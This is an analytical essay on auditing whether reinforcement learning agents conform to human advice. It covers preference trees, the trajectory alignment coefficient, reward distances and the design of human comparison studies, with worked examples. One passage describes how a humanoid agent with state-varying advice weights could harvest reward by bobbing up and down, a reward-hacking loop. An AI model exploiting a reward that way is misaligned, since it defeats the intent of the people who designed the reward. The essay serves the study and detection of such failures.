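The paper's third equation, which defines the winner of a match, has a slip that anyone repeating the method should know about. It compares the two states' values of T_r, while the surrounding text says to compare their shaped rewards. T_r comes from the person's tree, and the winner of each of the person's matches has a higher T_r than the loser. A tournament run on the printed equation would therefore reproduce the person's tree exactly, whatever the agent had learned. Verma and colleagues did find a mismatch, so they must have used the shaped reward. (The labels also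 change meaning: 0 marks a win for the first state in the person's tournament, and 1 marks it in this equation.)

To see how z decides a match, suppose an upright state has R = 1.0 and F = +1, and a bent state has R = 1.4 and F = −1. With the same weight in both, their shaped rewards are 1.0 + z and 1.4 − z, which are equal at z = 0.2. At z = 0.5, upright wins by 1.5 to 0.9. At z = 0.1, bent wins by 1.3 to 1.1, and at z = −0.5 it wins by 1.9 to 0.5. In general, the order flips at

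$$z^* = \frac{R_{\text{bent}} - R_{\text{upright}}}{F_{\text{upright}} - F_{\text{bent}}}$$

This is the task reward that the person's choice costs, divided by the advice reward that it brings.

The learned weight z can differ between states. Here the upright state scores higher than the bent one only if their two weights add up to more than 0.4. If z is 0.1 in the upright state and 0.2 in the bent one, the bent state scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1, even though both weights are positive. An auditor who checked only the signs of the weights would miss this.

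The same calculation works for the four postures. This table gives each one a task reward, takes F from the tree above, and lists the shaped rewards at four values of z.

| Posture | R | F | z = 0.5 | z = 0.22 | z = 0.1 | z = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.00 | +1 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Leaning | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Crouched | 1.30 | −1 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
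| Bent | 1.40 | −1 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.30 | 1.90 |

At z = 0.5, every match ends as it did for the person, so the trees are identical. At z = 0.22, straight still wins the tournament, but crouched beats leaning in the first round and takes leaning's place in the tree. Verma and colleagues wanted this kind of detail because it shows the person which part of their advice the agent gave up.

At both z = 0.1 and z = −0.5, bent beats straight, crouched beats leaning, and bent wins the final. The tree is therefore the same for an agent whose advice weight is a little too small and one that trains on the opposite of the advice. The full rankings differ, since straight outranks leaning at z = 0.1 but not at z = −0.5. The tree doesn't show this difference because the agent's tournament never compares those two postures.

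### The humanoid experiment

Verma and colleagues tried the method on Humanoid-v2, an older version of the walking task, with two kinds of advice. For comparison, they trained an agent with PPO on the task reward alone.

In the first case, the advice was identical to the task reward, F = R. The learned weight was roughly constant across states, and the agent's tree matched the person's. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that preference trees correctly show when an agent is using advice as intended.

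This case cannot show that much. If F = R and z is constant, the shaped reward is (1 + z)R, which ranks states in the same order as R for any z above −1. At z = 0, the agent ignores the advice and the trees still match. The case does show that the method avoids a false alarm when there is no mismatch. Because F is R, however, it does not test the conversion from tree to reward, where the formulas look weakest.

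In the second case, a person compared pictures of the robot and preferred it standing straight. The trained agent scored close to the optimum, but in its preference tree, bent postures ranked above straight ones. Verma and colleagues conclude that the agent had to reject the advice.

The trees support the claim that the shaped reward ranked these states differently from the person. They don't show why, because the paper doesn't report the learned weights for this case and, as the table above shows, weights of 0.1 and −0.5 can lead to the same tree. A third tournament decided by the task reward alone would have helped, and it would have needed no further work from the person. If the task reward already ranked the bent states higher, a small or zero weight would be enough to explain the result. If it ranked the straight ones higher, the advice term must have reversed the order.

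Still pictures also don't show speed, which affects the task reward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, the current task gives 5 for every step on which the robot is healthy, plus 1.25 times its speed. A straight robot moving at 1 metre per second gets 6.25 per step before penalties, and a bent one moving at 2 metres per second gets 7.5. If the speeds were swapped, the straight robot would get the higher reward, but the pictures would look the same.

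So the person was judging only posture, while the reward depended on both posture and speed. Verma and colleagues don't report the speeds of the states in their trees, so some of the bent postures may have scored higher because the robot was moving faster in them. An auditor could reduce this risk by pairing states with similar speeds, or by comparing average rewards over many states with the same posture. The paper also doesn't measure how upright the finished robot walked, so we don't know whether the mismatch in its reward affected its gait.

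### Can people read the trees?

A tree is useful to an adviser only if the adviser can understand it. Verma and colleagues showed 20 participants the two trees from the second case, without the red and green highlights that mark bent and straight postures in the paper. When asked, all 20 recognised that the trees implied different preferences. The participants were then told that the first tree showed a preference for a straight posture and asked whether they believed the second showed a preference for a bent one, and 17 of the 20 (85%) agreed.

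The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds because the study reports no control in which participants saw two identical trees, or two that differed only trivially. A participant who called every pair different would have been right. Differences are also easy to spot, since a single changed result can rearrange the pictures. The researchers did not ask participants whether a difference was large enough to worry about, which is what an adviser needs to know.

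The second question strongly hinted at its answer. It named one posture for the first tree and offered the opposite posture for the second, and the people answering had presumably just decided that the trees were different. An open question, such as "What does the second tree favour?", would have been a better test. Wording can matter a lot in this kind of research. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested changes to the question people answer when comparing robot-style trajectories or similar behaviour. One change led to better-aligned learned rewards, while another had no consistent benefit. Even if we ignore the wording, 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%.

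The study makes it plausible that people without special training can get something useful from a preference tree, but it is still unknown how often a tree would mislead them.

### How much of the ranking a tree contains

The knockout saves the person work by leaving most pairs uncompared. With eight states, it compares 7 of the 28 pairs. If the judge is consistent, some of the other rankings can be inferred. For example, if straight beats leaning and leaning beats crouched, straight must also rank above crouched. Counting these inferred rankings, a full eight-state tree settles 12 pairs and leaves 16 open. The settled share shrinks as the number of states grows, and a 64-state tree settles 192 of 2,016 pairs, less than a tenth.

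The two trees also don't cover the same pairs. With eight states, only the four first-round matches are certain to be the same in both tournaments. When a match has different winners in the two trees, the later pairings differ too. At z = 0.22 in the table above, the agent's final is between straight and crouched, a pair the person never judged. Crouched ranks third for the agent, behind bent, but reaches the final because bent lost to straight in the first round, so a reader could easily mistake crouched for the agent's second choice.

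An auditor can avoid the changing match-ups by keeping all seven of the person's matches and checking which state has the higher shaped reward in each. This gives a count, such as agreement on 5 of 7, without any more work from the person. In the four-posture example, the agent agrees with the person on 3 of 3 matches at z = 0.5, 2 of 3 at z = 0.22, 1 of 3 at z = 0.1, and none at z = −0.5. The count differs between the two agents whose trees were identical.

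Verma and colleagues expect a "significant deviation" in the structure of the agent's tree to mean a deviation from the advice, but they don't define how to measure the difference between two trees or how large it must be to count as significant. This hardly mattered in their humanoid experiment, because one tree favoured straight postures and the other bent ones. But it would matter if an agent followed most of the advice, or if a developer wanted to know whether a second round of training had brought the agent closer to it.

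### Later work

All the direct evidence comes from one simulated robot, one training method and two kinds of advice. Verma and colleagues presented the work in 2022 at a workshop of IROS, a robotics conference, and planned extensive tests with other tasks, advice and training methods. No such tests seem to have appeared, and nobody else seems to have repeated the experiment or developed the trees further. Verma's 2024 CV lists only the workshop version.

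Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, cite the earlier paper as background but work on a different problem, learning a reward from people's comparisons of image sequences. They use each environment's built-in reward in place of the person's, and judge the method by how well the trained agent scores on it. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can learn a preference, but it doesn't cover the case where a separate task reward competes with that preference.

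Other researchers have made the reward itself readable. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn a reward function as a decision tree and use it to look for misalignment. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to simulated fast-jet flights, using a tree that scores a whole flight and gives a rationale for the score. These reward trees have little in common with Verma and colleagues' preference trees, which record which sampled states beat which. A reward tree is a set of rules that the agent trains on, so a person can read the rules instead of inferring them from examples.

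*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the original set-up, since its agents train on a task reward plus a weighted human reward. To test whether the human reward had an effect, it compares their behaviour with that of an agent trained on the task reward alone, measuring task performance and safety across many runs. Verma and colleagues' audit of the humanoid includes no such comparison.

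### When a state's reward is misleading

Even with more comparisons and a proper measure of distance between trees, the audit would still judge states by their immediate rewards. In the humanoid task, a robot lunging forward at 3 metres per second earns 8.75 before penalties, so it wins the comparison with one walking upright at 1 metre per second, which earns 6.25. But if the lunging robot's torso drops below 1 metre on the next step, the default settings end the run and it earns nothing more, while the upright robot can go on for up to 1,000 steps.

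An example with potential-based shaping makes the problem precise. Suppose an agent in a start state can go to A or B, and the run ends after either. Entering A gives a reward of 1, and entering B gives 0. Now add shaping with γ = 1 and a potential of 3 at B and 0 everywhere else. Entering B now gives 0 + 3 = 3, and leaving it gives −3. The rewards for A don't change.

| Choice | Reward on entering | Reward on leaving | Return |
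|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | −3 | 0 |

If the auditor scores each state by the reward for entering it, B scores 3 and A scores 1. But the return is 1 for A and 0 for B, so a well-trained agent always goes to A. A person who advised the agent to choose B would see matching trees and be wrongly reassured, while a person who advised A would see a mismatch even though the agent does exactly what they asked.

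Scoring each state by the reward for leaving it would rank A above B, 0 to −3, but only because of the potential chosen here. With a potential of −3 at B, the reward for leaving B would be 3, and B would again rank above A. No rule for assigning rewards to single states can fix this in general, so it is safer to compare the returns of whole trajectories, as the trajectory alignment coefficient does.

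## Scoring agreement over whole trajectories

The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, introduced it in 2025. With earlier methods, such as one by Knox and MacGlashan, developers could only find out whether a reward function was misaligned. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, so developers can also see how serious the disagreement is and whether a new version has reduced it.

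To compute it, an auditor takes the pairs of trajectories that the person has compared and works out each trajectory's return, using the agent's reward function and discount factor. The auditor then checks whether the trajectory that the person preferred has the higher return. Pairs that the person never compared don't enter the calculation, so their ranking can have gaps. The score is Kendall's tau-b, a statistic for comparing rankings that dates from 1945:

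$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P counts the pairs where the person prefers the trajectory with the higher return under the reward, and Q counts the pairs where the person prefers the one with the lower return. X₀ counts the pairs where the person has a preference but the returns are equal. Y₀ counts the pairs where the person is indifferent but the returns differ. The formula leaves out pairs where the person is indifferent and the returns are equal.

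The first bracket is therefore the number of pairs on which the person has a preference, and the second is the number in which the reward function gives the two trajectories different returns. Without ties, both equal the total number of pairs, and the score is (P − Q) divided by that total. A score of 0.5 then means agreement on three pairs out of four, and a score of 0 means agreement on half, which is what coin tosses would give on average. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, use this simpler form to screen reward functions for a racing game. They also replace the return with the average reward per step, because their clips differ in length.

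A tie lowers the score less than a reversed pair does. Suppose a person has ranked ten pairs and the reward orders eight of them the same way. If it reverses the other two, the score is 0.6, but if it gives them equal returns, the score is 8/√(10 × 8), or about 0.89. Ties can therefore inflate the score of a reward that is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, since all runs that miss the goal have the same return. If every trajectory has the same return, the second bracket is zero and the score is undefined.

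### The driving example

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a self-driving car. A run has a return of 10 if the car arrives safely, 0 if it stays parked, and −50 if it crashes. The example also includes a gamble, in which the car sets off with a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. Including gambles makes sense because an agent usually can't choose an outcome directly, only a way of driving that makes some outcomes more likely than others.

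The reward ranks safe arrival first, then the gamble, staying parked and crashing. A person would probably rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, so they would swap the two middle options. Four options make six pairs, and the two rankings disagree on one of them:

$$\sigma = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Both rankings put safe arrival first. An agent skilled enough to arrive safely every time will do so under either one, so its score will not reveal the disagreement. The disagreement matters when the agent is still learning to drive, or when the road is icy and it cannot get the risk of crashing below 10%. In those cases the reward favours setting off, but the person would want the car to stay where it is.

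A larger penalty for crashing solves the problem. If a crash has a return of c, the gamble is worth 9 + 0.1c, which is below 0 when c is below −90. At c = −100, the gamble is worth −1 and the score rises to 1. At c = −90, the gamble and staying parked have equal returns, and the score is 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, however much the person cares about it. A reward that ranked staying parked above arriving safely but otherwise agreed with the person would also score 0.67, and an agent that followed it would stay parked. So the auditor should list the compared pairs along with the score.

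Expected returns also take some care to estimate. If an auditor watches ten runs of the gamble, there is a 35% chance that none ends in a crash, in which case the gamble would seem to be worth 10 instead of 4.

### Why harmless shaping drops out

Potential-based shaping can reverse the ranking of single states, but over an endless run its payments add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state s₀. If G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two runs before shaping, the difference between their shaped returns is

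$$G'_1 - G'_2 = (G_1 - G_2) - \left[\Phi(s_0^{(1)}) - \Phi(s_0^{(2)})\right]$$

When both runs start in the same state, the term in square brackets is zero and the ranking can't change. The same holds for gambles if their starting states come from the same distribution, because their average starting potentials are then equal.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that when the starting distributions differ, some potential always reverses the preference. For example, suppose the first run has a return of 5 and the second a return of 3. If the potential is 4 at the start of the first run and 0 at the start of the second, the shaped returns are 1 and 3. An auditor therefore has to pair runs that start in the same way.

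These proofs assume that runs go on forever. If a run stops after T steps, the payments add up to

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

and the first term depends on where the run stopped. Suppose two ten-step clips of the humanoid both begin upright, and one ends upright and the other bent. With a potential of 1 for upright and 0 for bent, and γ = 0.9, the clip that ends upright gains an extra 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That is enough to reverse the ranking if the other clip was ahead by less.

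If the episode really ends there, developers can prevent this by setting the potential of the final state to zero. An auditor who has cut the clip from a longer run can subtract the leftover term, provided they know the potential, or use longer clips. With γ = 0.99, a clip of 50 steps keeps about 61% of the final potential, and one of 500 steps keeps less than 1%. (Ma and colleagues' undiscounted averages don't cancel in the same way, so their version of the score lacks this guarantee.)

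Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes the score. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change it if the runs are endless, because every return rises by the same amount. But when episodes differ in length, a constant favours the longer ones. The humanoid's reward of 5 for each healthy step is such a constant, and it strongly rewards the robot for not falling.

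### Scoring a shaped reward

Suppose an auditor has four runs of the humanoid from the same starting state, and the person prefers the robot to be as upright as possible. The table gives each run's task return and advice return, followed by its shaped return at four constant advice weights.

| Run | Task return | Advice return | z = 0.2 | z = 0.4 | z = 0.6 | z = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
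| Upright throughout | 10 | 9 | 11.8 | 13.6 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| Mostly upright | 11 | 6 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 14.6 | 15.2 |
| Mostly bent | 13 | 3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 15.1 |
| Bent throughout | 14 | 0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| **Alignment coefficient** | | | **−1** | **−0.33** | **0.67** | **1** |

At z = 0.4, the advice has corrected two of the six pairs, but the bent runs still rank above the upright ones. At z = 0.6, only the two middle runs are in the wrong order. The coefficient therefore measures partial conformance, which Verma and colleagues' preference trees did not.

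As with the preference trees, an advice weight that is too small and a negative one can get the same score, here −1. It helps to compute the coefficient for the task reward as well. If the task reward scores −1 and the shaped reward scores −0.33, the advice moved the ranking closer to the person's. If the task reward scores 0.67 and the shaped reward scores −0.33, the advice term moved the ranking away from the person's, which is a good reason to check for negative weights. If the task reward already scores 1, a perfect score for the shaped reward is no evidence that the advice had any effect.

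Potential-based advice with a constant weight leaves the coefficient unchanged, as it should in an audit, apart from the leftover term in short clips. But if the weight varies by state, as it can under BiPaRS, the advice rewards may no longer cancel. Suppose the potential is again 1 for upright and 0 for bent, with γ = 0.9, and the learned weight is 1 in bent states and 0 in upright ones. Straightening up then gives a reward of 0.9, while slumping carries no penalty. A robot could collect this reward repeatedly by bobbing up and down, like the bicycle that rode in circles. The coefficient can reflect this problem only if the person has compared a run like that with an ordinary one.

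Scores based on only a few pairs are also unreliable. Ma and colleagues found that the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict clearly better than chance which trained racing agents a judge would prefer.

### Two tests with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helped 11 reinforcement learning practitioners choose between reward functions for a task called Hungry-Thirsty. In this task, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food and water in the corners, and should spend as little time hungry as possible. It can't eat while it is thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Practitioners in earlier research had struggled to design rewards for this task.

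Participants received a ranking of 12 runs, with video clips, which they understood to come from a domain expert. They then compared reward functions two at a time and judged which better reflected the expert's preferences. Each participant did this under three conditions: seeing the reward functions alone, with their coefficients, or with the coefficients and a chart of where the rankings differed. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward performed better.

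| | Reward functions only | With coefficient | With coefficient and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reward chosen | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time (seconds) | 661 | 334 | 393 |

With the reward functions alone, six of the 11 did no better than guessing, though three made no mistakes. The differences in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but those in time were not. The times also exclude the initial work of ranking the 12 runs.

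Eleven people is a small sample, but each worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between participants matter less. I worry more that the expert was not a real person.

The task's evaluation measure, the time the agent spent without hunger, determined both the ranking and which choices were correct. A real adviser may be inconsistent or care about something the evaluation leaves out, such as posture.

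Most of the choices were also lopsided. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on the worse one avoided hunger for fewer than two of 200 steps on average, compared with about 30 to 52 steps for the better one. The study is good evidence that the coefficient helps people avoid a disastrous reward, but much weaker evidence that it helps them choose between two decent ones.

In the second study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, another 11 practitioners had a harder task. They tuned the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. This time the preferences came from a real person, one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. The participants watched 15 of those pairs. Five participants saw the returns of both runs in each pair, updated whenever they changed a weight. The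 other six saw the same returns plus the coefficient. This comparison is stricter than the one in Hungry-Thirsty because the first group could in principle have counted the agreements themselves.

The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward function and tested them in 125 landings. The average success rate was 20% without the coefficient and 63% with it, with standard errors of 20 and 18 percentage points. When five people average 20%, the standard error can reach 20 points only if one scores 100% and the rest score zero. So in the group without the coefficient, one participant's agents must have succeeded nearly every time and the other four participants' agents almost never. A second participant with that much success would have doubled the group's average. The reported p-value of 0.042 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would probably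 have missed the usual 0.05 threshold.

Participants with the coefficient also reported a lower workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times in the other group. (This led the researchers to train reward functions on a smoothed version of the coefficient instead.)

Both studies favour the coefficient as a design tool for specialists, but no adviser in either study judged whether a finished agent had taken their advice. The Hungry-Thirsty participants' comments are still useful for an audit. Most liked the version with the chart best, and one explained that it showed exactly which trajectories were aligned. Two liked the coefficient without the chart least because it seemed too condensed.

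### Distances between reward functions

The coefficient requires only a person's choices. An older approach measures the distance between two reward functions, so someone has to write the person's reward down first. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why subtracting one function from the other would not work. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but not which policies it favours, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but favour opposite policies.

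Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a better distance, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right]$$

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. This conversion removes any potential-based shaping. If m is the average potential, shaping adds the following amounts to the four terms, in order:

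$$[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)] + [\gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s')] + [\Phi(s) - \gamma m] + [\gamma m - \gamma^2 m] = 0$$

EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Computing the distance doesn't require training an agent, and a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward in place of the other.

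Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it includes transitions that can't happen, such as a robot lying flat one moment and running the next. DARD, a later distance by Wulfe and colleagues, uses the environment's actual transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that EPIC's standard form requires access to all transitions, which is feasible only in small environments.

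Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances called STARC, based on a theorem about which changes to a reward leave the order of all policies intact. The order stays the same if developers add potential-based shaping, multiply the reward by a positive number, or move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both is equivalent to a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. STARC distances correct for this third change, while EPIC and DARD don't. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order.

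In a test with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and the actual loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Distances are harder to interpret in continuous environments. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a version that differed only by potential-based shaping. They estimated the distance at about 0.90, although the true distance was 0. Their estimate for the reward's exact opposite was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the alternative rewards in the expected order, so they can help an auditor decide which of several rewards is closest.

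To check advice conformance, it may be more useful to compare the shaped reward with R than with F, the obvious choice. A comparison with F inherits any errors in F, and the shaped reward should differ from F because it also has to reward the task. Comparing with R doesn't require the person to rank anything. A STARC distance of zero would show that the advice term leaves the order of all policies unchanged, whatever the advice weights are. A positive distance would show that the advice changed the order, but not whether the change was in the person's favour.

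The coefficient can also compare two written reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, apply it to 500 trajectories with the same starting state, in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic. They prefer it to training an agent and measuring its performance, partly because training takes a lot of computation and partly because performance depends only on the behaviours that the reward ranks highest. In one insulin task, reward functions that a language model wrote from a very detailed description of the true reward function scored only 0.21 on average.

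### Agreement on states and agreement on behaviour

Comparing rewards state by state, though simpler, can miss the disagreement in the driving example. Suppose the person's reward gives −100 for a crash, the agent's gives −50, and the two are otherwise identical. Both rank driving safely above being parked and being parked above crashing, so their rank correlation across states is 1. But because the agent's penalty for a crash is too small, the gamble is worth 4 under its reward and −1 under the person's, and only the agent's reward favors setting off.

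Conversely, a low correlation across states may be harmless if it comes from potential-based shaping.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, report both kinds of measure for agents that learn from several teachers with conflicting preferences. The teachers were computer programs with known rewards, which made it possible to check the learned rewards directly. These are the results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot:

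| Method | Rank correlation across states | Trajectory alignment coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LEMUR | 0.945 | 0.856 |
| FPbRL | 0.648 | 0.933 |
| PbMORL | 0.512 | 0.343 |

LEMUR's learned rewards matched the teachers much better across states, but those of FPbRL, an earlier method that aims for fairness between teachers, ranked whole trajectories slightly better. This is weak evidence that FPbRL's rewards were better overall, because the difference in the coefficient is small and the trajectories came from only a few policies (six in LEMUR's case). But it shows that the two measures can rank the methods differently. On a second robot, a simulated cheetah, the measures largely agreed.

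Adikari and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. If an auditor finds a high correlation across states but a low coefficient, they should check the sizes of the rewards, starting with rare and serious events such as crashes. If the coefficient is high but the correlation is low, they should check for potential-based shaping before concluding that the agent has departed from the advice.

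## Collecting human comparisons the audit can rely on

To compute the trajectory alignment coefficient, an auditor needs a person's choices between pairs of runs. The auditor decides what the person sees, which runs to pair, how many pairs to show and how to word the question. Each of these decisions can change the score a lot, even when the agent stays the same.

### States, clips or full runs

Still pictures are the quickest to judge, but they don't show speed or what happens next. Verma and colleagues used them in their knockout pairing. Clips show movement, and full runs also show how things end, but full runs can take a long time to watch. The racing agents in the Gran Turismo study needed 10 to 30 minutes to finish a race, so Ma and colleagues showed their judge only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever was shorter.

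Comparing full runs is safest when they are short enough to watch. A person who sees only a clip may judge it by where the robot is heading, while the clip's return includes only the rewards inside it.

If chance affects the outcome, a single run can mislead. Someone who watches a reckless driver's lucky run may well prefer it to a careful driver's slow run. The auditor can show several runs from each agent side by side, but a handful of runs will usually miss a rare crash, so it is better to tell the person the odds of a crash.

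The display also has to show whatever the advice is about. Torque is hard to see in a video, so an adviser who asked for low torque needs a torque gauge next to the video.

### Which runs to compare

The trained agent is the most convenient source of runs. But if the humanoid has learned to stoop all the time, the person can only choose between one bent run and another, and will probably pick the faster or steadier one. The shaped reward probably ranks them the same way, so the coefficient comes out near 1 even though the person never had the chance to choose an upright robot.

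A similar blind spot appears in the experiments of Wang, Ou and colleagues in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. They took 50 runs of a simulated cheetah from a fast agent and 50 from a half-trained one, and treated the fast agent's runs as preferred. They then scored several reward functions on these pairs. One function added a bonus for keeping the body at a certain height, large enough to divert the agent substantially from running, but its coefficient was still 1, the same as for the true reward. The result was the same on a grid where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door.

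Wang and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparisons are too coarse, but the choice of runs seems at least as much of a problem. Every pair compared a fast agent with a half-trained one, and neither had learned to give up speed for height. If the bonus is large enough for a run that does so to outscore a fast one, a single pair containing both would have revealed the problem. Their own measure uses a series of policies that improve step by step from the half-trained agent to the expert, and checks whether the reward function ranks them in that order. The true reward scored 0.99 and the reward with the large bonus scored 0.52. They add that a high score is evidence for a reward only within the range of the runs supplied, and this limit applies to the coefficient too.

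*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends collecting runs that differ in kind, for example from agents partly trained on different reward functions, or from human demonstrations. An agent trained on another reward goes to places that the audited agent has learned to avoid, so the person comparing runs can judge those places too. The appendix describes a narrower method for the 12 runs in the Hungry-Thirsty study, which came from agents partly trained on the task's own evaluation measure. Four runs were poor, four middling and four good.

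That gives a good spread of skill. But an audit of advice also needs runs that show similar skill and follow the advice to different degrees. With the humanoid, an auditor could train one agent on the task reward alone, one with the advice added and one with the advice subtracted, and take runs from early and late in each agent's training. The agents don't have to be good, as long as they behave differently.

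The mix of pairs also affects the coefficient. Suppose 30 of 40 pairs are easy, each showing a robot walking upright and a robot falling over, and the other ten are hard, each showing a slow upright robot and a fast bent one. A reward that ignores the advice will agree with the person on the easy pairs and disagree on the hard ones, so its coefficient is 0.5. On the hard pairs alone, it is −1. If only five of the 40 pairs were hard, the same reward would have an overall coefficient of 0.75.

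The auditor should therefore report a separate score for pairs where the task and the advice conflict. The auditor can look for likely conflicts in advance by choosing pairs that R and F rank differently. Since F is only a guess at what the person wants, the auditor should also include some random pairs. The auditor should choose all the pairs before looking at how the agent's reward ranks them, and should leave out any that developers used to fit F, because the fitting has already pushed F towards agreeing with the human choices on those pairs.

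### How many comparisons

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested how few runs would be enough in Hungry-Thirsty. The researchers scored 54 reward functions on 1,200 runs, scored them again on smaller sets, and used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly the two sets of scores ordered the reward functions. Averaged over 50 draws, the correlation was 0.83 with 12 runs, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.83 means that the small and large sets identified the same reward function as better aligned in about 91% of pairs.

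This is encouraging for a developer choosing between reward functions, but an auditor usually has one agent and wants to know how well it conforms. The correlation depends only on the order of the 54 scores. If using 12 runs made every score 0.2 too high, the correlation would still be perfect.

There are other reasons to doubt that 12 runs would be enough elsewhere. The grid is tiny, and every run had the same starting position and layout of food and water. A humanoid has many more ways to behave well or badly. As in the study with practitioners, the evaluation measure stood in for the expert, so the rankings were perfectly consistent. Even so, the correlation with 12 runs had a standard deviation of 0.105 between draws, so some sets of 12 did noticeably worse than the average. Ranking 12 runs also takes a consistent person about 30 comparisons, out of 66 possible pairs.

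An auditor can work out how much uncertainty comes from the number of pairs. Suppose the agent's reward agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs, there are no ties, and no run appears in more than one pair. The coefficient is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a range for the true rate of agreement:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

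Here p̂ is the observed agreement, 0.8, n is the number of pairs, and z is a constant, 1.96 for a 95% interval, not the advice weight. The interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.93. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the agreement minus 1, so it could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.86, which means the agent might follow the person's ranking closely or hardly at all.

| Pairs | Agreements | 95% interval for agreement | Range for the coefficient |
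|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 0.55 to 0.93 | 0.10 to 0.86 |
| 60 | 48 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.36 to 0.76 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.42 to 0.73 |
| 400 | 320 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.52 to 0.67 |

Halving the range takes roughly four times as many pairs. Even with agreement on all 15 pairs, the true coefficient could be as low as 0.59. These intervals also account only for chance in which pairs were sampled. If the auditor took every run from a stooping agent, 400 pairs would give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

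To find out whether retraining has helped, an auditor should use the same pairs before and after and count the ones that changed. Suppose six pairs that didn't agree with the person before retraining now do, and one that agreed no longer does. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. The split is therefore weak evidence of improvement, even though the coefficient has risen by 0.67 on 15 pairs.

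### When pairs share a run

The table assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a run are not. If a consistent person prefers run A to run B and run B to run C, they must also prefer A to C, so the last comparison adds no information about their preferences. One unusual run can also affect many pairs.

Suppose a person ranks 12 runs, and the reward gives the same ranking except that the person's last choice comes first. This reverses 11 of the 66 pairs, so the coefficient is 0.67. If the auditor treats the pairs as independent, the Wilson interval for the coefficient is 0.45 to 0.81. But a single run causes all 11 disagreements, and without it the coefficient would be 1.

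The cleanest remedy is to use each run only once, so 15 pairs require 30 runs. If the person has already ranked a set, the auditor can instead resample whole runs:

1. Draw 12 runs at random from the 12, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the coefficient over the pairs that contain two different runs.
3. Do this a thousand times or so and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

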